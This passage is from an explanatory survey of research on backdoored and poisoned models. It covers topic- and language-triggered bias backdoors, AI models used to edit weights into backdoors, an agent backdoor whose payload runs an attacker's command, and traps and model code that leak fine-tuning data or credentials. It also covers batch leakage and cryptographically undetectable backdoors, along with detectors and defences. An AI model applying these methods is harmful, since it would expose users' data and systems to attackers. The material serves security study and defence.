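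Before the attack, the model's answers on these topics scored 0.13 on a measure of negativity, which is not an attack success rate. The most effective method raised the average to 0.48, using training answers that GPT-4 had written under instructions to be negative. With training answers from the Llama model itself, two standard fine-tuning methods averaged only 0.21 to 0.29. Most of the backdoored models scored within 0.05 of the original's 0.46 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and would have passed a routine check.

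Backdoors meant to create positive bias had little effect. The best score for any method was 0.10, compared with 0.13 without a backdoor. Das and colleagues point out that the model was already quite positive about all three topics. The scale also leaves little room below 0.13, so the experiment may detect negative bias better than positive bias.

### Speakers of one language

A user's language can also be the trigger, which lets an attacker target a group whose members are just writing as they normally do. In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer any question in a chosen language with either a demeaning statement about its speakers or a wrong answer.

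The attack worked well on the kind of question the attacker had trained for. With German as the trigger, Llama-3.1-8B gave the demeaning payload for 98.8% of German common-sense questions and none of the English ones. The attack success rate also exceeded 90% for most other combinations of model, language and question set, but GLM-4's rate on school science questions was between 26% and 63%. A DeepSeek model wrongly gave the payload for 41% of English common-sense questions, which would expose the backdoor almost immediately.

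The German backdoor did not carry over reliably to new tasks. On a chat version of the same Llama model, training on the common-sense questions gave 97.8% success on that set but between 5% and 70% on five others. Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by searching for wordings that stopped the backdoor from working and training the model on those too. They report improvements of up to 37%, but on the Llama chat model, the average success rate across six tasks rose only from 51% to 56% for German and fell from 29% to 23% for Italian.

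Language is also an imprecise way to choose victims. A backdoor triggered by German affects everyone who writes to the model in German, wherever they live, but not Germans who write to it in English.

### One user or one organisation

There is less evidence for triggers that identify a single user or organisation. Zeng and colleagues give two illustrative examples: a request to an AI agent that mentions a particular company's code repository, and the name of a particular server that the agent comes across while working. Their experiments used other strings as triggers.

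Other phrases have worked as triggers, which suggests that a company's name would too, since a language model processes it as just another string. But the attacker can't rely on the input to identify the user. A face recognition system receives the person's face, whereas an anonymous question to a language model may contain nothing that identifies the user. An agent working inside a company is more exposed, because it reads file paths, server names and documents that often include the company's name.

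The attacker would also need the backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, such as the name of a similarly named competitor. Attack success rates don't measure this, and most of the studies above did not test it.

### Backdoors written by AI models

In all the weight edits described so far, a person with some expertise decided which weights to change and how to compute the new values. Two studies in November 2026 instead gave this work to general-purpose AI models, along with a plain-language description of the desired backdoor.

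In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the editor was DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive commercial model, on a low reasoning setting. It was asked to build a backdoor that would make a small language model call positive reviews negative if a certain symbol appeared at a certain place in the prompt. Similar strings, including the same symbol elsewhere in the text, were not supposed to trigger the backdoor. The editor had several hundred labelled reviews and could test its changes on the target model, but it could not train the model and had no advice about which weights to edit.

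Liu and colleagues ran 18 sessions on three target models with 0.8, 1 and 3 billion parameters. Half the sessions used film reviews, and the rest used reviews of businesses. All 18 produced a working backdoor. The attack success rate averaged 99.2% overall and 97.6% on the type of review the editor had not seen. A session took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74 in fees for the editor.

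Clean accuracy did not fall on average, and scores on general benchmarks changed by less than 2 percentage points, but one edited model lost 6.25 points on a test of school mathematics. In another session, the editor changed only 6,144 of the target's 1.24 billion weights.

It was harder to keep the backdoors from firing on strings similar to the trigger. The editor's first attempts raised the error rate on these strings by 25 to 55 percentage points. After it used the test results to revise its changes, the final backdoors raised that rate by less than 4 points on average. But backdoors built with business reviews raised it by 9 to 10 points when the researchers tested them on film reviews, which are longer and more varied. An attacker who wants to target one company's name would face the same difficulty. A defender who tests a model on a wide range of text is more likely to see misfires.

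The study tested only a simple case, in which every target model chose between two answers in a fixed prompt. The largest model had 3 billion parameters. The results provide little evidence about whether the same editor could install a payload that involves writing text or using tools.

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, made the job much harder by withholding examples of the task and not letting the editors run the target model. The editors received the weights and a description of the backdoor, and the researchers tested each edited model only after the editor had finished. The targets were a small network that reads handwritten digits, a photograph classifier with about 11 million parameters, and a language model with 0.5 billion parameters that sorts news articles by topic. The table shows the attack success rates for five editors.

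| Editor | Digit reader | Photograph classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Before any edit, the language model gave the target answer on 0.9% of triggered articles, and four of the five editors barely raised that rate. The fifth, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded by changing 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total, and clean accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.5%. In the digit reader, it changed six weights with no measurable loss of accuracy.

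An edit that changed few weights could still damage the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed fewer weights in the photograph classifier than any other successful editor, but the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 92% to 69%. Even without the trigger, the classifier gave the attacker's label to about a quarter of the photographs that should have had a different one.

The editor in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* was also a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and it succeeded every time on language models up to six times as large. The tasks differed, but it most likely did better there because it had examples and could test its work. Anyone with a copy of an open model can also use examples and test their work, so the results with feedback better indicate what an attacker could achieve. The results without feedback show how quickly the stronger models are improving at reading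 weights directly.

Wang and colleagues evaluated only the edited models they received back, and they did not keep complete records of repeated requests. Their figures therefore don't show how often a new request would succeed or how often an editor would refuse. They also don't report what the edits cost.

### Dormant neurons in AI agents

The November 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft targeted agents, whereas the two earlier studies gave the backdoored model nothing to act on. Its models were also much larger, with 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters. The researchers call their attack Lazarus because it brings dormant neurons to life. A dormant neuron is a unit with almost no influence on the model's normal output, like the spare units that Hong and colleagues reused in image classifiers.

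The payload is a fixed command, and the attacker must edit about one neuron for each token in it. This limits the payload's length, but even a command of a few tokens can download a program from the attacker's server and run it with all of the agent's permissions, including access to passwords and source code. The team used a harmless command in its main tests.

The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Terminal-8B. They used 23 recorded examples of an agent at work, only seven of which contained the trigger. They refined the edit with a few hundred short training steps on the chosen neurons, without training the whole model. The model then predicted the full payload in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none of those without it.

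The attack was less effective on the 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B. With one type of trigger, it succeeded 51% of the time with 23 examples and 84% with about 2,400. The edit had little effect on the model's mathematics scores. The original model completed 41 of 88 agent tasks, and the edited versions completed 37 each. Each task was attempted only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

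Programs that run agents expect commands in different formats, and the attacker may not know which program the victim uses. A single edit fitted on several formats worked in 26% of triggered cases with one program included in the fitting, 75% with another, and 40% with a program that was not included. A backdoor that works less than half the time is still dangerous in an agent that runs all day, because the command has to succeed only once.

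Most of these figures come from recorded sessions. The researchers gave the model the text up to a certain point and checked whether it predicted each token of the payload when given the earlier ones. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller test would let triggered agents generate text and act freely. Using recorded sessions also makes it hard to compare the results with those of Hu and colleagues, who installed a similar command by poisoning but tested it by letting the model act freely. The Microsoft team needed far fewer examples, but it also needed access to the weights.

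In February 2026, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, came up with the attack's central idea, that dormant neurons could each produce one token of a longer payload. The researchers shared the finding with security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, then spent several months developing the attack and looking for defences before publishing it.

The edit leaves unusual patterns in the weights, and the team built a detector for them that needs no reference model. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 up to two hours to inspect each model without any hints. Astra identified 73% of the edited models but gave no verdict on 99% of the clean ones. Opus cleared 93% of the clean models but also 41% of the edited ones. All the edited models were variants of the same three originals with the same kind of edit, so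 these rates may not hold for other kinds of backdoor.

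## Models built to leak their users' data

Companies fine-tune open models on medical records, customer emails and source code, often on their own computers to keep the data private. If an attacker planted a backdoor in the model beforehand, fine-tuning can store some of that data in a form the attacker can later retrieve. Other backdoors take data from people who only send requests to the finished model.

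### Why a weight update can contain a training example

Suppose a unit with three weights and a bias receives the input x = (2, −1, 3). Raising the first weight by a small amount raises the unit's sum by twice that amount, because the first input is 2. Raising the bias raises the sum by the same amount. Training moves each number in proportion to its effect on the error, so the first weight moves twice as far as the bias, the third moves three times as far, and the second moves as far as the bias but in the opposite direction.

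Let x be the unit's input and g the rate at which the error changes with the unit's sum. The gradient is gx for the weights and g for the bias, so dividing the first by the second gives x. If a training step changes the weights by (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) and the bias by 0.1, the input was (2, −1, 3). Anyone who has the unit's weights and bias from before and after the step can recover the input exactly, without knowing g or the learning rate.

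This works only if a single example changed the unit. Suppose a second input, (0, 4, 1), moves the bias by another 0.1. The weights have now changed by a total of (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and the bias by 0.2. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (1, 1.5, 2), which is the average of the two inputs and matches neither. A normal fine-tuning run blends thousands of examples in this way.

### Traps for single examples

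Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered pretrained models so that certain units, which they call data traps, each capture one training example and then stop activating. A data trap's bias is low enough that very few examples activate it. The first one that does causes a large error, which leads to a large update. The update stores the example and makes the unit output zero for the rest of the run, so later examples don't overwrite the first.

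When an example activates the trap, the trap pushes the classifier strongly towards an arbitrary answer. That answer is usually wrong, so the training update pushes the trap down and it shuts. If the answer happens to be right, the update can push the trap up instead, and it stays open and collects a useless mixture of examples. This should happen to about one trap in 100 when there are 100 possible answers, but to about half of them when there are only two.

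Most of the pictures recovered from a small image classifier with 64 traps were indistinguishable from the originals. Transformers were harder because they process a text as separate tokens, and independent traps would each capture a word from a different sentence. Feng and Tramèr therefore built groups of traps that capture successive positions in the same sentence. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on about 5,500 short questions and recovered 16 texts. Most were complete questions, some with a few stray words at the end, but one was a jumble of several questions. They also recovered recognisable greyscale copies of whole photographs from a vision model.

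The traps lowered the vision model's accuracy after fine-tuning to 82.6%, compared with 95.0% for the original model. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could compensate by starting with a larger model. Some fine-tuning runs broke down, and the published results exclude them. The experiments covered only fine-tuning of the whole model, not adapters.

The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights to read the traps, and could get them if, for instance, the customer has published them. Feng and Tramèr also recovered a picture from a small network by querying it fewer than 10,000 times, but they assumed that the attacker could submit any list of numbers as an image.

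Poisoning has achieved less against this kind of data. Feng and Tramèr cite work from 2022 and 2023 in which poisoning made models memorise more of their training data. The extra memorisation makes existing extraction methods more effective, but it doesn't store a training example where the attacker knows to look.

### What the traps mean for differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. A training method satisfies it at level ε if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. The factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 3,000 for ε = 8. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how far each example can move the weights and adds random noise at every training step.

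Developers sometimes accept a weak limit, such as 3,000, because they expect the real leakage to be far lower. The proof behind DP-SGD assumes a worst case, in which some weight responds to only one example and the attacker sees every training step. Feng and Tramèr built models for which the first assumption is nearly true. The attacker queries the model on one chosen example before and after fine-tuning, and the change in output indicates whether that example was in the training data.

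The calculated leakage was between 64% and 73% of the proven limit, although the attacker never saw the intermediate steps. When the limit was ε = 8, the leakage was about 5.8, which still corresponds to a factor of more than 300. The mathematical guarantee held, but a customer who starts from an untrusted model can't assume that the real leakage is much smaller than the guarantee allows. The experiments used a small image network with most of its layers frozen.

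A different paper also called *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) describes tampering with a pretrained model so that an attacker can more easily tell whether a given example was used to fine-tune it. The method works on common image and language models, and the attacker only has to query the fine-tuned model. It can confirm a guess about the training data but does not recover unknown data. The paper recommends that developers publish checksums so that users can recognise altered copies, but checksums would not help if the original developer were the attacker.

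### When the provider questions the finished product

In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a provider who releases an open model and later has only ordinary user access to a customer's product. Before release, the provider trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a user's query from its training data. After a customer fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat queries from the customer's fine-tuning data, which the provider has never seen.

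The team fine-tuned four Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on two datasets of 5,000 examples, one of general instructions and one that included financial questions. Without knowing how any of the queries began, the attacker recovered at most 76.3% of them word for word. When the attacker knew every query's first word and how many queries started with it, the figure reached 94.9% on the largest model. Larger models generally leaked more. The backdoor did not noticeably reduce scores on general tests, so those tests would not have revealed it.

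In the tests that produced the 76.3% figure, the attacker tried between 50 and 300 likely first words and requested 2,000 responses for each. An operator might notice that many near-identical requests, but the study did not test this. The model also invents plausible queries, and the attacker can't always tell them from real ones.

The table shows how several changes to the fine-tuning affected the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the general instructions. Overlap is the share of the output that matches a real query, counting from the first word. For example, two ten-token texts that share their first six tokens have an overlap of 60%.

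| Model and fine-tuning | Average overlap | Best of ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| Backdoor, normal fine-tuning | 29.8% | 63.5% |
| Backdoor, adapter only | 30.6% | 63.1% |
| Backdoor, quantized afterwards | 30.2% | 66.0% |
| Backdoor, safety examples added | 33.9% | 72.4% |
| Backdoor, trained on answers only | 5.2% | 14.3% |

The last row matters most for a customer. Several popular training libraries by default train the model to predict the user's queries as well as the answers, which is how it memorises the queries. When Zhang and colleagues left the queries out of the error calculation, the overlap fell below that of a model without a backdoor. They present this as an explanation of why the attack works, and conclude that none of the defences they tried was satisfactory. But leaving out the queries looks like a simple protection for anyone who only needs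 the model to learn the answers. It may not protect the answers, which the study did not try to extract.

DP-SGD also stopped the attack, but it greatly reduced the model's accuracy. On a Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics, it cut the average overlap from 50.9% to about 1% and accuracy from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. Longer fine-tuning made the leak worse. Asking for training data in different words exposed a backdoor triggered by a plain request for such data, but not one triggered by meaningless text.

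This backdoor enters the model through training examples, so an attacker who could only poison the provider's data might also be able to install it. The simpler of the two training methods used about 4,800 special examples, and the study did not test whether an outsider could plant enough of them. The closest result from poisoning alone is the pre-training experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in which models learned to repeat their confidential instructions. Those instructions were in the model's input, whereas the private text here is only in the weights.

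### Secrets stolen by code that comes with the model

Passwords and access keys are harder to extract than ordinary queries because they are random strings that may appear only once in the training data. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried Zhang and colleagues' approach on such strings and recovered none.

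Their own attack alters the code that comes with the model and leaves the published weights unchanged. Nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models they surveyed on Hugging Face required users to run code supplied with the model. That code runs during fine-tuning, even on a computer with no internet connection. The altered version looks for text formatted like a credential and makes the model memorise it. Once the customer puts the model online, the attacker retrieves the secrets with ordinary queries. Each secret comes with a check code, which lets the attacker tell real secrets from invented ones.

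The team planted artificial secrets in three datasets, making up about 0.37% of the tokens, and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The attacker recovered 98.4% of the secrets from a programming dataset, 100% from medical questions and 99.1% from emails. Performance on the intended tasks fell by 1% to 3%, and training took 13.8% longer. The attack has limited capacity. When secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, the attacker recovered 67% of them, or 85% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

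Finding real secrets is a separate problem, because they don't all follow a known format. In a collection of real company emails, the code found 98.9% of the sensitive passages Li and colleagues were looking for, but about one in six of the passages it selected was a false alarm.

Code review did not reveal the theft. Four automated scanners raised no alerts, and neither Gemini 3 Pro nor GPT-5.6 Sol recognised it in 30 audits between them. Language models did better at finding backdoors in a model's architecture in the study by Langford and colleagues, but the code here was written to look like routine engineering. A filter on the model's output blocked most secrets in plain text but only 6% of disguised ones.

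DP-SGD with ε = 4 reduced recovery to zero, but on tasks the model had to learn from fine-tuning, it also removed more than half of the improvement. Li and colleagues add that malicious code could switch the protection off, since both run in the same program. The more direct defences are to refuse code from untrusted suppliers and to remove credentials from the data before training.

According to Li and colleagues, earlier poisoning attacks that increase leakage assume that the attacker already knows the target, so they are poorly suited to finding unknown passwords. The poisoned agent in *SilentCall* stole credentials it had never seen, but it took them from the user's computer rather than the fine-tuning data.

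### One user's request in another user's answer

Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch to make full use of the hardware. Inside the model, the batch is a table with a row for each request. Most models handle each row separately, so one person's request can't affect another person's answer.

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, removed the separation between users' requests in the same batch by adding a few operations to the model's architecture. The attacker sends a request that contains the trigger. If another user's request is in the same batch, the altered model can copy that user's answer into the attacker's, or replace that user's answer with the attacker's. Both attacks always work once the trigger is present, because they only copy data from one row of the batch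 to another.

A third attack changes how the model processes the victim's request. It can make the model repeat the question before answering, which exposes the question as well as the answer. The team tested this on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, making the change at seven places in each. At the best place, the models repeated the question 93% to 100% of the time. The attack could also make every model refuse to help, or tell users that it had to report them to a security team. At some places the attack worked less than 10% of the time, but an attacker can test them all in advance and choose the best.

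The attacker doesn't control who else is in the batch, so targeting a particular person would be difficult. Küchler and colleagues consider it more realistic to eavesdrop on whoever happens to be there, for example to gather material for phishing.

Poisoning alone can't make a model leak one user's data to another if the architecture keeps their rows separate, because poisoning changes only the weights and can't add a path between rows. Some architectures already have such a path. Küchler and colleagues cite earlier work on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. In some of these models, one user's request can affect another's, although extracting data this way is inefficient.

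### Checking where the information flows

Küchler and colleagues also designed a check that can prove a model keeps users' data separate. It gives each user's input a numbered label and follows the labels through every operation in the architecture. If any value in one user's output could depend on another user's input, the check flags the model.

Keeping a full list of user labels for every number would be slow, so the check keeps only the lowest and the highest. A number that depends only on user 2's data has 2 for both. If the model adds it to a number from user 3, the result has a lowest label of 2 and a highest of 3, which shows that the two users' data has mixed. Later operations can only lower the lowest label or raise the highest, so the two labels stay different. The weights have no user label because they are the same for everyone.

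The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because the check follows every path that data could take, including paths that stay inactive on ordinary requests. This makes it much stronger than searching the code for suspicious patterns. However, it detects only leakage within a batch, so it would not detect a data trap or a backdoor that changes a user's own answer.

The team ran the check on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe and found leakage in 269, all apparently accidental. The cause was a form of quantization that rounds activations while the model runs. This method sets the rounding scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's request can slightly change everyone else's results. Küchler and colleagues think this leakage would be hard to exploit.

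The other 1,050 files received no verdict. The check works only on models in ONNX, a format that describes a model as a graph of operations, and it needs fixed input sizes and a rule for every operation. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes. Each proof covers only one set of input sizes, and an attacker could design a backdoor that activates at another. An operator therefore has to check every version it deploys.

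## Backdoors that inspecting the weights cannot reveal

Hong and colleagues believed, without proof, that no single defence could catch every handcrafted backdoor. Cryptographers have since proved that certain backdoors escape whole classes of tests, including tests not yet invented. Each proof applies only to certain kinds of model and depends on what the tester can see and how long the tester can compute.

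### Three strengths of undetectability

The definitions all use the same game. A coin toss decides whether a tester gets an honestly made model or a backdoored one, and the tester has to say which it is. A test's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of honest models it flags. For example, a test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.1. Guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has 1. A backdoor is undetectable by a given kind of test if no test of that kind has an appreciable advantage.

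In the weakest version, the tester can only choose inputs and see the model's answers. In a stronger version, the tester can read every weight, but the test must be efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. This rules out trying every possible secret key. In the strongest version, the tester also has unlimited computing power. A backdoor can then escape detection only if backdoored weights follow almost the same probability distribution as honest ones.

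Proofs about efficient tests assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, as nearly all cryptography does. Every proof must also define an honest model, and that definition can greatly affect what the result means in practice.

### Digital signatures as triggers

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm secretly keeps the ability to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It can sell this service to applicants.

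Their first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The public key isn't enough to produce a signature.

A toy version of RSA, a well-known scheme, shows how this is possible. The public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33, and the secret key is 7. To sign the message 4, the owner computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can compute 16³ = 4,096 and confirm that dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone could work out the secret key from numbers this small, so real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also scramble the message first so that nobody can start from a signature and work back to a message that fits it.

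The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The attacker combines the original network with a routine that uses the public key to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the routine replaces the network's answer with the attacker's. Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged.

The original and backdoored models therefore differ only on inputs with a valid signature. Finding such an input without the secret key would mean forging a signature, which a secure scheme makes infeasible. Reading the weights doesn't help, because they contain only the public key. Seeing other triggered inputs doesn't help either, because a secure scheme resists forgery even by someone who has collected many signatures on other messages.

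This construction works on any classifier, and the attacker doesn't need the training data. It also undermines attempts to certify that a model is robust (that small changes to an input can't alter the model's answer). The attacker could start with a perfectly robust model and produce one in which a small change can alter the answer to any input, and no efficient set of queries would reveal the difference.

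However, the backdoor is undetectable only to someone who can query the model but not read its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check in the weights, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider it easy to find there. A defender who finds it knows that the model has a backdoor but still can't produce a trigger. The attacker builds the check directly into the model instead of teaching it through poisoned labels, so the limit that Kaneko proved for poisoning doesn't apply.

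### Tampering only with the random numbers

Efficient tests of the full weights cannot detect the backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction. The construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The developer draws that layer's weights at random. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and takes its cosine, and training sets only the weights that combine the units' outputs into a yes or no.

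The attacker runs this method exactly as the customer specified, on the customer's data, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. The attack works because shifting the cosine's input by half a cycle flips the sign of its output.

As a simplified example, suppose the secret pattern is (1, 0, 1, 0) and one unit has the weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.8 and −0.4. Adding the pattern to any input raises the unit's sum by 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. The unit outputs the cosine of this sum, measured in cycles, so adding one and a half cycles flips the output's sign. The attacker draws every unit's weights so that the pattern changes the unit's sum by roughly a whole number plus a half. Adding the pattern to an input then flips the sign of every unit's output, and the final answer switches between yes and no.

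To anyone who doesn't know the pattern, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish the two without solving a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base new encryption standards on the same kind of problem because they expect it to resist quantum computers. The proof holds even if the tester has the training data and the random numbers used in training. A customer could therefore verify every step of the training and still receive a backdoored model, unless the customer controlled the source of the random numbers.

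Anyone who has an original input and its triggered version can copy the backdoor, because subtracting the first from the second reveals the secret pattern, which works on every other input too. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make a more damaging criticism, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone who doesn't know the pattern can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the attacker's, so the backdoor, though well hidden, gives its owner no real advantage over anyone else.

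The construction is also limited to networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Modern networks have many layers, and training changes the random weights they start with. Goldwasser and colleagues present their result as a proof of concept and leave open whether a similar backdoor could survive further training. They built another backdoor for one-layer networks with ordinary ReLU units, using a statistical problem called sparse PCA. Later work has applied this problem to larger models.

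### The sparse PCA problem

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data varies most. In the sparse PCA problem, a tester receives t lists of d numbers each and must decide whether the data varies more than expected in some hidden direction.

In the ordinary case, every number is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so each list has the distribution N(0, I). In the other case, somebody has added a new random multiple of a secret vector v to each list. The vector has length 1 and is sparse, meaning that only k of its d entries are not zero. The multiples have variance θ. The resulting distribution is N(0, I + θvvᵀ), which has variance 1 + θ in the direction of v and 1 in every direction at right angles to it.

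Suppose d is 4, θ is 1 and v is (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). The first and third numbers in each list then have variance 1.5 instead of 1, and a correlation of one third with each other. With enough lists, a tester could find the pattern by checking all six pairs of positions. If v has 22 nonzero entries out of 512, there are more than 10³⁸ sets of 22 positions to check.

Faster methods exist, and ordinary PCA finds the direction if θ is large. But researchers believe that no efficient method works when θ is much smaller than k√(log d / t). The main evidence is a link to the planted clique problem. In that problem, any two people in a crowd know each other with probability one half, and the task is to tell whether somebody has introduced a small group to one another so that everyone in the group knows everyone else. Nobody has found an efficient method for groups much smaller than the square root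 of the crowd's size, and an efficient method for sparse PCA when θ is this small would provide one.

### Hiding a backdoor in a pretrained classifier

The incoming weights of each unit in a layer can serve as one of the lists in the sparse PCA problem. This is straightforward when the weights are random, but trained weights follow a distribution that nobody can write down. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adding random noise to a trained image classifier.

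Their attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, in which every unit receives every number from the layer before. For each unit it alters, the attacker replaces the trained weights w with

w + η + ξs

Here η is noise drawn independently for every weight, with variance τ². The vector s is a secret sparse direction shared by all the altered units in the layer, and ξ is a random number drawn for each unit, with variance σ².

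The attacker finds s before changing any weights. They search for a faint pattern that strongly pushes the network's internal vector when added to any image, and they derive s from the average push. The pattern changes no colour value by more than 24 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker gives the target answer the largest ξ. For example, if ξ is 2 for the target and −1 for its closest rival, and the pattern pushes the vector by 5 along s, the target's score rises by 10 and the rival's falls by 5. Ordinary images have only a small component along s, so the extra term should affect them much less.

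To prove that the backdoor is hard to detect, Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with one whose weights are w + η, the same trained weights with only the noise added. If an efficient detector could tell the two models apart, somebody could use it to solve a sparse PCA problem. They would multiply the lists by τ, add them to the trained weights w, and run the detector on the result. This would be exactly the noise-only model if the lists were ordinary noise, and exactly the backdoored model, with θ = σ²/τ², if they contained a hidden direction. The detector would therefore solve the sparse PCA problem, which researchers believe no efficient method can solve. Choudhary and colleagues extend the proof to several layers by changing one layer at a time.

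The experiments tested three kinds of network on three image datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Images | Network | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: noise only | Accuracy: backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
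| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT-Small | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT-Small | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The attack worked best on CIFAR-10, with success rates between 93.5% and 99.6%. Clean accuracy fell by up to 9.1 percentage points, a larger drop than most of the backdoors described earlier caused. ViT-Small, an image transformer, lost at most 1.4 points.

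Three published detectors that search for triggers had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling the backdoored models from the noise-only ones. This figure makes them look better than they were, because Choudhary and colleagues tested ten models of each kind per combination and ignored the sign of the difference, so guessing would usually score above zero too. The best detector, UNICORN, reached 0.5 on two of the nine combinations but did little better than chance on most of the others. None of the three compares the weights with those of the original model.

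### What the proof compares

The theorem covers the difference between a backdoored model and a copy of the original with only noise added. It doesn't cover how a backdoored model differs from the original itself or from an honestly fine-tuned model.

Choudhary and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that the noise-only model has no backdoor. It gave the same answer as the original on 97.2% to almost 100% of test images, depending on the network and dataset. A detector that is never wrong would have to pass it, and so could not flag the backdoored model. Eggen and colleagues object that such a model would not arise naturally. A practical detector could flag both kinds of model. Few honest suppliers have a reason to add random noise to the last layers of a classifier, so false alarms on such models would do little harm.

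A defender who holds the original weights is in a much better position than the theorem suggests. The defender usually wants to know whether anyone has altered the copy, and subtracting the original weights from it answers that. The proof also allows the tester to do this subtraction, but it concerns whether the result is η or η + ξs, and telling these apart is still the sparse PCA problem. If the supplier claims to have passed on the original, any difference is evidence of tampering. If the supplier claims to have fine-tuned it, the defender has to judge whether the changes look like fine-tuning, and the theorem doesn't show that this is hard. The defender can also avoid having to check the copy by using the original.

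The backdoors in the experiments were also far stronger than the theory suggests an attacker can hide. The theorem requires θ to be much smaller than k√(log d / t), which is about 17 for ResNet-18 (d = 512, k = 22 and t = 10 altered units). In the experiments, θ was between 419 and 1,164 times k, or at least 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the requirement concerns very wide networks and that they saw no systematic increase in θ/k with width. But the theorem requires θ to become small relative to k√(log d / t), and a constant θ/k doesn't achieve that.

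When θ is 9,200, the typical length of ξs is about four times that of the noise meant to hide it. A defender who subtracted the original weights and ran ordinary PCA would immediately see that most of the ten differences lie close to a single line.

A drop in clean accuracy can also reveal the backdoor. ResNet-18 scored 86.8% on CIFAR-10 with only the noise and 78.3% with the backdoor. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so it should almost never distinguish the two models if they met the theorem's conditions. A defender who knows what accuracy to expect could often notice the drop, though not for ViT-Small, which lost only 0.2 points. The experiments show that a strong backdoor can evade three existing detectors, but not that it would evade every efficient one.

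### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor meets the strongest definition, but only for networks that satisfy three constraints. The first layer must be a fixed matrix of random numbers that compresses n inputs into m values, where m is smaller than n. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, neither magnifying small differences too much nor erasing large ones. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as the pixel values of an image usually are.

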